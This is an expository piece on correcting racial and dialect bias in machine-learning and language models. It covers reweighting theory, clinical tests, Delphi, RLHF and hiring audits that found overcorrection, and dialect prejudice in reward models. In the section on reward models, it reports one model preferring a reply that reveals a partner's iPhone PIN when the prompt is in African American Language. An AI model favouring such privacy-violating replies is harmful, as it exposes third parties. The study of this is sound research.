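Developers find the remaining unknown, *λ*, by repeated retraining. They set *λ* to zero, train a model and measure the bias in its answers. They then subtract a fixed multiple of that bias from *λ*, recompute the weights and train again. For a model that sees only race, the panel's bias is 0.2 × 4 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.5, or −0.16. If the multiple is 1, *λ* rises to 0.16 after the first round and settles near 0.169 after the second. The odds of a yes are then 1.97 times as high as before for Black applicants and 0.84 times as high for white applicants, which brings the yes rate for both groups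 to 45.8%.

This answer can change depending on which groups developers list as protected. Jiang and Nachum's published procedure replaces *c* in the weights with a marker of group membership and gives each protected group its own *λ*. If developers list both Black and white applicants, as Jiang and Nachum did in their tests involving race, the result is still 45.8%. If they list only Black applicants, the procedure leaves white applicants' chances unchanged and raises Black applicants' chances to 50%.

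### What their theorem guarantees

Jiang and Nachum's main theorem is that training on the biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the fair labels with a somewhat different mix of cases. This holds because, for any file, the weight times the judges' probability of an answer equals the fair probability of that answer times a number that depends only on the file. That number changes how much the file counts, but not which answer the model learns for it. In the panel example, Black applicants as a group count about 13% less than white applicants.

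A second theorem guarantees that a sufficiently flexible model will approach the fair function as the data grows, but the guaranteed rate is slow. With *n* cases and *D* inputs, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/(4 + 2*D*)), so with ten inputs, halving it takes about 17 million times as much data. Models may do much better in practice, and the guarantee improves if the inputs are closely related.

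Both theorems depend on the assumption about how the judges went wrong. KL divergence becomes infinite if the judges sometimes give an answer that the fair function rules out. The theory therefore doesn't cover, for example, a panel that rejects 40% of Black applicants whose files show beyond doubt that they deserve a place.

Jiang and Nachum compared their reweighting method with two alternatives on five public datasets, using four definitions of fairness. One adjusted the outputs of a finished model, and the other added a fairness penalty during training. Reweighting left the least bias in 15 of the 20 comparisons. On COMPAS data about reoffending, with equal selection rates as the goal, their measure of bias fell from 0.20 to 0.02 while the error rate rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. On the Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000, the measure fell from 0.12 to 0.004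 and the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't test the central claim. The researchers measured errors against the recorded labels, so even a model that had recovered the fair labels would appear to make more errors. The income and reoffending records also don't contain experts' verdicts.

Another of their experiments did use known correct labels, but it didn't involve race. They took images of handwritten digits and changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". An ordinary model trained on the corrupted labels identified 88.2% of new digits correctly. Their method reached 96.2%, close to the 97.9% achieved with the true labels. But they had given the method the proportion of digits that should be 2s, which was a tenth, and developers rarely know the equivalent figure for a panel's verdicts.

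### Whose labels are wrong

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, make a simpler assumption about how verdicts go wrong. Judges label one group correctly. In the other group, they overlook each deserving person with some fixed probability, whatever the file contains, and never approve anyone undeserving. The two groups are equally deserving. Developers can then leave the first group's data alone and multiply the weight of each yes in the second group by:

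*Z* = (yes/no ratio in the first group) / (yes/no ratio in the second group)

For the panel, *Z* is (400/400)/(60/140), or 2.33. The 60 shortlisted Black applicants now count as 140, equal to the number rejected, so a model given only race scores both groups at 50%.

| Method | Odds of a yes, Black applicants | Odds of a yes, white applicants | Score for both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic reweighing | × 1.99 | × 0.85 | 46.0% |
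| Jiang and Nachum | × 1.97 | × 0.84 | 45.8% |
| Blum and Stangl | × 2.33 | unchanged | 50.0% |

All three methods close the same gap. In each row, the figure for Black applicants is 2.33 times the figure for white applicants. The methods differ in how much of the correction they apply to each group, because each is based on a different assumption about whose labels are wrong.

Classic reweighing keeps the overall share of yes verdicts at 46%. This makes sense if the panel shortlisted the right number of people but gave white applicants some places that should have gone to Black applicants. Jiang and Nachum's method also treats some of the white acceptances as mistakes, because it assumes that bias affected the verdicts on both groups. If the fair rate were 50% for everyone, the closest pair of rates to it with a 20-point gap would be about 54% for white applicants and 34% for Black applicants,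 whereas the panel's rates were 50% and 30%. Blum and Stangl's factor is the only one that fits what the panel did, which was to reject deserving Black applicants and judge everyone else correctly. Developers who had only the panel's verdicts could not tell which of these assumptions was correct.

### When the model has to say yes or no

The difference between 46% and 50% matters when an organisation uses the scores themselves, but it may matter less when the model outputs "yes" for everyone who scores above 50%.

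Suppose the model sees a strong or weak summary of each application, and half of the applicants in each racial group have a strong one. In both groups, 80% of applicants with strong summaries and 20% of those with weak ones are deserving. The panel, which reads the full applications, still overlooks 40% of the deserving Black applicants.

| Black applicants | Deserving | Shortlisted by the panel | Rejected by the panel |
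|---|---|---|---|
| Strong summary (100) | 80 | 48 | 52 |
| Weak summary (100) | 20 | 12 | 88 |

Without correction, a model that is also given race will reject all 200 Black applicants, because the panel rejected most of those with strong summaries and most of those with weak ones. It will accept all 400 white applicants with strong summaries, because the panel shortlisted 80% of them, and this widens the panel's 20-point gap to 50 points.

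Blum and Stangl's factor gives the 48 shortlisted applicants with strong summaries the weight of 112, against 52 rejections. The model therefore accepts the Black applicants with strong summaries and still rejects those with weak ones, which is the best possible result from these summaries. The other two methods produce different scores but the same decisions, because they also raise the score for strong summaries above 50% and leave the score for weak ones below it. Choosing the wrong assumption would therefore not change any decision here.

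### Which fairness rules recover the best model

Developers can also search for the model that agrees most often with the labels while satisfying a fairness rule, instead of reweighting the data. Blum and Stangl asked which rules would lead to the best model when one group's labels are biased. But developers have to use the biased labels to check whether a model satisfies the rule, so the best model may appear to break it.

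In the original panel example, the best model shortlists every deserving applicant and nobody else. Requiring equal error rates would rule this model out. Measured against the panel's labels, it wrongly accepts 40 of the 140 rejected Black applicants and none of the 400 rejected white applicants, so it seems to favour Black applicants.

A weaker rule, which computer scientists call equal opportunity, requires only that deserving people in each group have the same chance of a yes. The best model satisfies it, because it accepts all 60 Black applicants and all 400 white applicants whom the panel shortlisted. The rule also prevents the model from rejecting every Black applicant, since it would then have to reject every white applicant too, at a large cost in accuracy. Blum and Stangl prove that the rule leads to the best model if:

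(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*) − *η*] > 0

Here *r* is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, *η* is the best model's error rate, and *ν* is the share of deserving people in that group whom the judges overlook. For the summaries above, these are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the left side is 0.47, so the condition holds comfortably. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best model errs less than a third of the time, the rule works as long as the judges don't overlook every deserving person in that group.

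Blum and Stangl also call equal selection rates inadequate. That seems too harsh when wrong labels are the only problem, because the best model shortlists half of each group, which satisfies the rule. Their counterexample concerns a different problem, in which deserving members of one group are missing from the data.

Reweighting also recovers the best model when wrong labels are the only problem, but it can fail if cases are missing as well. Suppose a quarter of each group is deserving, which is 60 of the 240 people in the disadvantaged group. Two-thirds of that group's 180 undeserving people are missing from the dataset, and the judges wrongly reject half of the 60 deserving ones. That leaves 30 acceptances and 90 rejections. The acceptance rate is 25%, the same as in the other group, so a developer would see no gap and leave the weights unchanged. But half of the deserving people are now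 labelled as rejections, and any further bias would lead the model to reject all 60. Equal opportunity still recovers the best model in such cases.

These proofs assume unlimited data and judges who overlook deserving people at random. If the panel mainly marked down Black applicants from certain colleges, a single factor of 2.33 would correct too little for those applicants and too much for the rest.

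### Tests in clinical models

Early results in medicine were encouraging. In *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) reviewed 12 studies. All eight that tried to reduce racial bias succeeded by their own measures. In one, a model for predicting postpartum depression flagged Black women only 0.31 times as often as white women. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.79 and worked better than removing race from the data.

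A higher ratio is an improvement only if the original labels undercounted Black women's depression. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) examines the case where the labels are accurate and the groups really differ. The paper simulates patient data 3,000 times, with a minority making up 20% of patients. In one set of simulations, 13.5% of the minority and 10% of the majority had the condition.

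Classic reweighing moved both groups' predicted risks towards the overall average. The model then missed 36.8% of minority cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority. The gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more minority cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap between groups would have thought the correction had worked.

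Most of the harm falls on the minority because the overall average is always closer to the larger group's rate. When the majority had the higher rate, its share of missed cases rose by only 2 points. Ionescu and colleagues found the same pattern with all six types of model they tried. With one type, a decision tree, reweighing created a gap of 4.3 points between the groups' rates of missed cases, which had been almost equal.

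The patients were simulated, and the models always had access to the group label, which developers of clinical models often remove. The result still shows that reweighing can harm the group it is supposed to help. Ionescu and colleagues note that postpartum depression could fit either pattern. If doctors screen Black women less often, the records undercount their cases, and raising their predicted risk may correct an error. If the records are accurate and Black women have a higher rate of postpartum depression, reweighing will hide some of their cases.

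### A test on biased human verdicts

Researchers can separate these possibilities when they have both the biased verdicts and the correct answers. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) used records of 856 students whose exam results were known. Lenders and Calders had earlier asked people to predict from the records which students would pass, and had primed them to underrate male students. The bias concerned sex rather than race, but the labels were real human judgements.

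Adriaensen and colleagues added a description of the bias to the training process, specifying how often judges turn a deserved yes into a no for each group. They left the labels unchanged and unweighted. The model predicts the fair verdict, and the training procedure uses the description to convert this into the verdict a biased judge would give, then compares that with the label. For the panel, a model that gives every deserving Black applicant a yes would fit the labels well, because the description accounts for the panel rejecting 40% of them.

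This method had a higher F1 score against the real exam results than massaging, deleting the student's sex, or adjusting the outputs to equalise selection rates. The other methods appeared to do better when they were scored against the biased predictions, so a developer with only the biased labels would have chosen the wrong method. Similarly, a developer who measures agreement with the panel will reject the fair model.

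The comparison favoured the new method in one respect, because Adriaensen and colleagues assumed they knew how often the judges had erred. But small mistakes in this error rate did little harm in their simulations, and they suggest estimating it from a small set of cases that have both biased and correct labels. This would take less of reviewers' time than relabelling everything. If reliable reviewers reread the files of a random 50 of the panel's 140 rejected Black applicants, they could estimate the number of wrongful rejections with a standard error of about 7. They would also need to reread some of the white applicants' files to check whether the panel had been too generous to them.

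## How corrective feedback shifts learned judgements

Relabelling and reweighting change the data before training. Developers can also let a model learn the original verdicts, look for mistakes in its answers, and train it on corrections. In the two main forms of this corrective feedback, people either supply the right answer where the model was wrong or rate its answers and say which they prefer. Companies use both on nearly every commercial chatbot.

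### Correcting Delphi

Delphi is a language model built in 2021 to predict people's moral judgements. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", which Delphi classifies as bad. Its answers on new situations matched crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time. Those workers were mostly educated white Americans, according to the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025).

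To test Delphi for bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups. This gave 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error each time Delphi disagreed with a statement.

To correct Delphi, its researchers took 78,131 questions that the public had typed into its online demo, about 16,000 of them related to race. At least three annotators saw each question with Delphi's answer and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Where annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the different answers. They then trained a second model, Delphi+, on the original judgements and the new answers.

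| Statements about | Delphi's errors | Delphi+'s errors |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 1.30% | 0.68% |
| Socio-economic status | 6.07% | 2.02% |
| Race and ethnicity | 0.63% | 0.13% |
| Disability | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Religion | 0.22% | 0.44% |

After the correction, the error rate for race fell by four-fifths, but this was a fall from five errors to one in 798 statements. Errors for religion rose from one to two in 456. These counts are too small for either change to be good evidence that the correction had an effect. The overall fall, from 105 errors to 55, is too large to attribute to chance, and Delphi+ predicted the original judgements about as well as Delphi did.

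Some of Delphi's errors may not have been due to prejudice, since it may often have treated the statements as descriptions of a world where poor people can't always exercise their rights. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi's error rate dropped to 0.19% without further training, lower than Delphi+'s rate on the original wording. The test is also weak evidence of how a model judges individuals, because a model could affirm every right in the Declaration and still judge a Black person's conduct more harshly than a white person's.

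Jiang and colleagues present the correction as a step towards reflective equilibrium, using principles of justice to check the public's judgements. But the researchers chose only the topics, and crowdworkers still supplied the answers, so the correction would not have removed a prejudice that most of the workers shared.

### Why a correction spreads to other cases

The annotators corrected the model's answers to the public's questions, not to the statements in the rights test, so the improvement must have spread from the questions to the test. A model computes all its answers from the same internal numbers, called weights, so changing the weights to fix one answer changes other answers too.

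The process is easiest to follow in a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds of a yes. Training on a corrected case begins by scoring the case and subtracting the score from the corrected answer, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The procedure then moves each weight in proportion to that error and to the case's value on the matching input. For any other case, the effect is:

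change in log-odds = step size × (corrected answer − score) × overlap

To find the overlap, multiply the two cases' values on each input and add up the results.

In the panel example, the panel shortlisted 48% of Black applicants with strong summaries, and suppose a model scores them at 48% too. It has three inputs: a constant 1 for everybody, a 1 for a strong summary, and a 1 for being Black. A reviewer changes one such applicant's rejection to a yes, so the error is 0.52. With a step size of 0.1, the correction has these effects:

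| Applicant | Overlap | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Black, strong summary | 3 | 0.156 |
| Black, weak summary | 2 | 0.104 |
| White, strong summary | 2 | 0.104 |
| White, weak summary | 1 | 0.052 |

The correction raises everybody's score, and only a third of the rise for Black applicants with strong summaries narrows the gap with their white counterparts. One correction doesn't show whether the mistake concerned race, strong summaries or the panel's general strictness. Reviewers can settle this by also confirming correct verdicts, such as the rejection of an undeserving Black applicant. In large language models, which have billions of weights, the overlap between cases depends on how the model represents them internally, but judgements of cases it represents similarly still tend to shift together.

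The choice of feedback also determines how far the correction goes. If developers train the model further on only the 40 deserving Black applicants whom the panel rejected, every answer is a yes, so training keeps pushing Black applicants' scores towards 100%, well past the 80% that white applicants with strong summaries receive. If they use all 1,000 cases, including the 40 corrections, the score for Black applicants with strong summaries settles at 80%, because a fifth of them are undeserving. Delphi+ was closer to the second approach because its training included the original judgements.

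Corrections spread similarly in tests of language models for stereotypes, though these tests don't involve expert verdicts. In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026), researchers corrected models only for gender and race, but scores for nationality, religion and socio-economic status also shifted. On a scale where 50 means no preference for stereotyped sentences, one small model went from 58.2 to 46.2, so it then preferred sentences that contradict stereotypes. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) reports that reducing one kind of bias sometimes made another worse. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) tested a less common type of language model and found that corrections mostly reduced all the biases, while the most biased categories remained the most biased.

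### Training on ratings

Companies that train chatbots on ratings usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher predicted ratings, while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. For a yes-or-no verdict, the ideal result of this process is:

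new odds of yes = old odds of yes × e^(*d*/*β*)

Here *d* is the predicted rating for yes minus the predicted rating for no, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Jiang and Nachum's reweighting formula has the same form, but its multiplier comes from a measured gap between groups, while the multiplier in RLHF comes from whatever the raters prefer.

Suppose the raters like to see Black applicants accepted, regardless of what is in their files. If their feedback multiplies Black applicants' odds of acceptance by 4.33, the chance of acceptance for those with strong summaries rises from 48% to 80%, which removes the bias in that group because white applicants with strong summaries also have an 80% chance. But the chance for Black applicants with weak summaries rises from 12% to 37%, while it stays at 20% for white applicants with weak summaries, so the bias among weak applicants is reversed.

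*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of overshoot in an early experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers asked models whether to admit a student to a law school class, changing only the student's race. With no special instruction, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student. When told not to rely on race and to reason first, it was 7 points more likely to admit a Black student.

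When the test was repeated at different stages of RLHF, more feedback reduced the gap without the instruction but didn't close it. With the instruction, the model treated the two races equally after about 600 training steps and favoured Black students after that. With reasoning added, it reached equality at about 200 steps. The feedback was meant to make the models helpful in conversation, not to equalise admission rates, so a developer who stopped at step 600 would have reached equal treatment by chance.

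### Fourteen models and one reversal

These models are long out of date, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on their 24,024 pairs of résumés. The only one from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 released from 2024 to April 2026, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

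Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap. Changing the name changed its verdict in 15% of pairs, compared with 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Where the verdicts differed, Llama's favoured the Black name in about 60% of pairs, while GPT-3.5-turbo's favoured the white name in 68%. Llama's gap was larger because names affected more of its verdicts, even though the effect was less one-sided.

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training first reversed the bias and then brought it closer to zero. OpenAI's models fit this account. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap was followed by one of 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024 and a negligible 0.14 in 2026. But the audit didn't compare models before and after post-training, and it included only one model from the period before the reversal. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and pretraining text. The gender results only partly support a shared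 cause. Models that favoured Black names tended to favour women as well, but Claude 3 Haiku had the largest preference for women, at 5.80 points, and no significant racial gap.

A gap near zero may also hide other differences. Ai2's *FairStress*, a set of tests released in October 2026, found that models can defend and explain their decisions differently depending on the group, even when the decisions look fair.

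### What a 413% increase means

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares models before and after post-training, a comparison that Gao and colleagues lacked. Its 29 models included ten pairs in which the same model was tested at both stages. For each of 177 occupations, every model made 400 choices between two candidates with different qualifications. The résumés explicitly stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave to each feature, using the same kind of log-odds formula as in the kidney-allocation method.

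Post-training increased the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. Both increases are measured against models that chose almost at random and barely responded to anything, including qualifications. The smaller gaps before post-training are therefore not evidence that those models selected candidates fairly.

| | Before post-training | After post-training | Change |
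|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on being Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | +413% |
| Weight on being disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | +152% |
| Weight on a year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | +326% |
| Black advantage, in years of experience | 0.20 | 0.24 | +21% |
| Disability penalty, in years of experience | 0.37 | 0.22 | −41% |

Relative to experience, race counts for only slightly more than before, and disability counts for much less. Relative to education, grades and skills, the Black advantage also grew, by 14% to 53%, and the disability penalty shrank by 25% to 44%.

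If post-training had only made the models' choices less random, it would have multiplied every weight by the same factor. Instead, it multiplied the weights on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5, the weight on being Black by 5.1 and the weight on being disabled by 2.5. So post-training seems to have added some preference for Black candidates beyond its general effect. For disability, the evidence suggests that post-training weakened the preference relative to qualifications, which makes "amplifies" a misleading description of what the models learned.

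The raw percentages matter when two finalists are otherwise identical. After post-training, a Black finalist's chance of beating an otherwise identical white finalist was 52.4%, up from 50.5%, and a disabled finalist's chance against an otherwise identical non-disabled one was 47.8%, down from 49.1%. But most candidates differ in their qualifications, and then the relative weights determine how much better qualified one has to be to overcome the other's advantage.

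The size of the preference also depends on the candidate's skills. Across all 20 post-trained models, stronger general skills raised a Black candidate's chances more than a white candidate's. Bertrand and Mullainathan found the opposite among human employers, who rewarded better résumés mainly when the name sounded white.

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in Olmo 3's post-training data, which its developers have published in full. Of the 110,295 safety examples, 5.1% mentioned race and 4.6% mentioned disability. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race. What a model learns about equality in conversation could well carry over to its hiring decisions. But the evidence comes from one family of models and three groups, and the researchers didn't retrain a model with more material on disability to see whether the penalty disappeared.

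### When the wording of the advertisement matters

Both hiring audits kept their instructions fixed, so they can't show how much the preference depends on the situation. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) instead varied the job advertisement, using 20 pairs with matching job titles. One version in each pair used inclusive language, such as "candidates from underrepresented backgrounds welcome", and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit". Six small models, given only a candidate's race, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to that candidate.

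| Candidate | Inclusive advertisement | "Cultural fit" advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

The wording reduced Black candidates' lead over white candidates from 1.29 points to 0.09. White candidates had the lowest average under both versions, so for the six models together the wording weakened the preference without reversing it. Mistral was the exception, rating non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones when the advertisement asked for cultural fit.

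Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the preference under inclusive wording "prosocial overcorrection". This is hard to establish from their task, because the models were recommending jobs to candidates, not choosing candidates for jobs. A recruiter has a reason to recommend a job to underrepresented applicants if the advertisement welcomes them, and a Black job-seeker has a reason to look elsewhere if the company wants people who mirror its traditional culture. Some of the difference may therefore be sensible advice. Still, Mistral's preference depended so much on the wording that testing a hiring model with a single advertisement could be misleading.

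### Is overcorrection a mistake?

A model meant to judge as an informed and impartial person would is wrong to favour either name in a paired test. Gao and colleagues likewise consider neither direction desirable. Kitahara and Yamaguchi note that fairness researchers disagree about whether favouring a historically marginalised group is a bias or a remedy, but warn that favouring any group could count as adverse impact under American employment guidance.

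Ganguli and colleagues write that overcorrection "may be desirable in certain contexts", such as decisions meant to make up for historical injustice, where local law allows it. Anthropic makes a related point about gender in a 2023 policy memo, that a fair model would match the real statistics in some situations and be neutral in others.

Another, more practical defence is that a model usually handles only one stage of hiring, and people handle the rest. A screening model that favoured Black applicants by 2 points might cancel out a later bias of the size that Kline and colleagues found at large employers. But that bias varied so much between companies that the same preference would be too small at some and unjustified at others.

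Equal résumés may also not mean equal ability if Black applicants had to meet a higher standard to get their earlier jobs, as in Rambachan and Roth's model. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences about groups are accurate. Even if the inferences are accurate, the models would be using race as information, which needs the same kind of justification as the race term in the kidney equation.

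These arguments could support a preference that somebody chose for a reason, but there is little sign that anyone chose the preferences in these audits. The transplant network based its credit on the waiting time each patient had lost, but Llama-3.1-8B's 3-point preference isn't tied to any measured disadvantage, and a larger Llama model released four months later has no significant preference.

The pattern across groups doesn't look like a remedy for injustice either. Wang and colleagues cite research which found that human employers give Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white candidates, and disabled candidates 41% fewer than non-disabled ones. A remedy would help disabled candidates at least as much as Black candidates, yet the post-trained models on average still penalise disabled candidates. VentureBeat's *Anthropic leads charge against AI bias and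 discrimination with new research* reports that an older Anthropic model was similarly inconsistent, favouring women and non-white people but disfavouring people over 60.

The panel's members could settle this for their own model by saying which principle they hold. If they believe that race should not count at all, a model that gives weak Black applicants 37% and weak white applicants 20% violates their principle just as the original bias did. If they believe only that race should not count against anyone, they could accept those scores if places were unlimited. With 460 places, some white applicants would lose a place because of their race, so the scores would violate both principles.

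## Bias that feedback leaves in place when race is only implied

Reviewers who check a model for racial bias usually look at clues they can easily change, such as a name or a stated race. But applicants also reveal race indirectly, for example by writing in African American English. Corrections that remove a penalty for names may leave a penalty for dialect in place.

In a model that adds up weighted inputs, correcting a case doesn't change the weight on any input that is zero for that case. Suppose a model of the panel has one input for a Black-sounding name and another for African American English in the cover letter, and has learned to subtract 1 from the log-odds of a yes for each. Reviewers then correct its verdicts on equally qualified applicants, all of whom write in standard English, until names make no difference. The model still subtracts 1 for African American English, because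 that input was zero in every case they corrected.

| Applicant's file | Chance of a yes before | Chance of a yes after |
|---|---|---|
| White name, standard English | 50% | 50% |
| Black name, standard English | 27% | 50% |
| Black name, African American English | 12% | 27% |
| No name, African American English | 27% | 27% |

The feedback has removed the penalty for names but has not reduced the penalty for dialect, because none of the corrected files contained dialect. A name-swap test on the finished model would show no gap. A large language model might do better if its internal representations of names and dialect are similar.

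### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this, which they report in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They placed each tweet in a sentence such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely a model was to continue with each adjective on a list. The score for an adjective is:

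average of ln[P(adjective given African American English) / P(adjective given standard English)]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. This paired test varies the dialect instead of the name, and its sentences never mention race. The researchers also ran it on tweets that were not matched for meaning, because speakers of different dialects often write about different things.

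The tests covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4 most strongly associated them with "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When dialect was the only sign of race, GPT-4's top five associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

The same method also revealed bias in decisions about jobs, court verdicts and sentencing. The models associated African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. Jobs they associated more strongly with African American English tended to have lower prestige, although this accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in prestige. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models favoured conviction 68.7% of the time for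 African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

No court would decide a case this way, and the probability of a word is not a decision in a real one. The trials are better evidence that dialect influences a model's judgements than of how much harm that influence would do in use. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, could explain the results, and found that neither did so adequately.

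### What human feedback changed

To test whether human feedback reduced bias, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. They scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Top adjectives for | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, when named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

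Feedback improved what the model associated with African Americans when they were named about ten times as much as what it associated with their dialect, and the improvement for dialect was small enough to be due to chance. One explanation that Hofmann and colleagues give is that people recognise open racism and remove it from training data or rate it down, but rarely notice prejudice about dialect. A rater who sees a low score for one applicant can't tell that the same letter in standard English would have scored higher. This explanation is simpler than their claim that feedback teaches models to mask their racism, since "mask" suggests an intention that the experiment didn't test for.

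GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did the feedback training themselves. They applied three methods of training on human preferences to Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, using Anthropic's published data on helpful and harmless answers. None of the three substantially changed the traits the model associated with each dialect, while its associations with named racial groups changed more.

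That contrast is less clear than it seems. When Barnhart and colleagues first trained the model to follow instructions, as companies usually do, preference training barely changed either set of associations, with average shifts of 0.05 for dialect and 0.03 for named groups. The original model also linked both very good and very bad traits with African American English, so it didn't start with a simple prejudice that feedback could have removed. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that general data about harmless answers does little to change how a model responds to dialect.

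### Tests on newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for racial bias in response to names and dialect. For names, the models answered yes-or-no questions about people in 211 short biographies. For dialect, they answered similar questions about 15 self-introductions, each in two versions with the same content.

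All 19 models were more likely to call someone hireable if the person had a Black name, by 3.1 percentage points on average, which is consistent with the overcorrection in other hiring audits. The correction didn't extend to every judgement about names, since 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. But all 19 were less likely to call someone hireable if the introduction was in African American English, by an average of 30.5 points, and 16 also rated the writer as less intelligent.

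Törnberg suggests developers have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. An auditor will notice if "Lakisha" scores lower than "Emily" on the same text, but few audits include the same text in two dialects. The study didn't examine how any of the models were trained, so this explanation remains a hypothesis, though it fits the results well.

The two gaps can also cancel out in an average. If they applied to the same applicants and added together, and one in ten applicants with Black names wrote in African American English, the average gap between Black and white applicants would be almost zero. An organisation that checked only for equal selection rates would find nothing wrong, even though the applicants who wrote in dialect were at a large disadvantage.

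The 30-point figure probably overstates the effect on real applications. Törnberg built the dialect versions by systematically applying a list of grammatical features, and people who speak African American English often write job applications in standard English. The study also had no version in informal standard English, so some of the penalty could be for informality.

A shortlisting model often has to compare applicants, and comparison can make the bias worse. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate matched tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When a model saw both dialect versions of a tweet together, the gaps between their ratings generally widened. For DeepSeek-V3, they grew by an average of 52%. Some other models, all versions of Llama, didn't show a consistent increase.

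They also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. If feedback had taught the models to be careful whenever race comes up, this should have reduced the bias. It did for two of the three models when they rated tweets separately, but two of the three became more biased when they saw the tweets side by side. Naming the dialect therefore doesn't reliably trigger the correction. Other behaviour also depends on whether an identity is stated or implied. Haq and Saldías (2026) found in *Dialect vs Demographics* that users who stated their race could get more guarded answers than users who only signalled it through dialect.

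### Reward models and African American Language

Feedback can also add to the problem through the reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings in RLHF. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on what they call African American Language and White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used a set of rules to translate the prompts and replies into African American Language.

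The 17 reward models picked the better reply less often after translation into African American Language, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model preferred a refusal in the mainstream English version but preferred the reply that gave out a PIN in the African American Language version. All 17 also scored translated replies lower than the originals, even when the prompt itself was in African American Language.

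The RLHF formula shows roughly how much such scores could affect a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot answers speakers of African American Language in their own dialect half the time. If mainstream replies score higher by *β*, the strength of the penalty for changing the chatbot, that share falls to 27%. If they score higher by three times *β*, it falls to 5%.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found the behaviour we would expect from such training. When continuing real tweets, all six models tested tended to prefer standard English, even when the tweet began in African American English. The preference was strongest after constructions such as "ain't nobody". But reward models may not be the main cause. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that nine models were already worse at predicting text in African American English before any feedback training.

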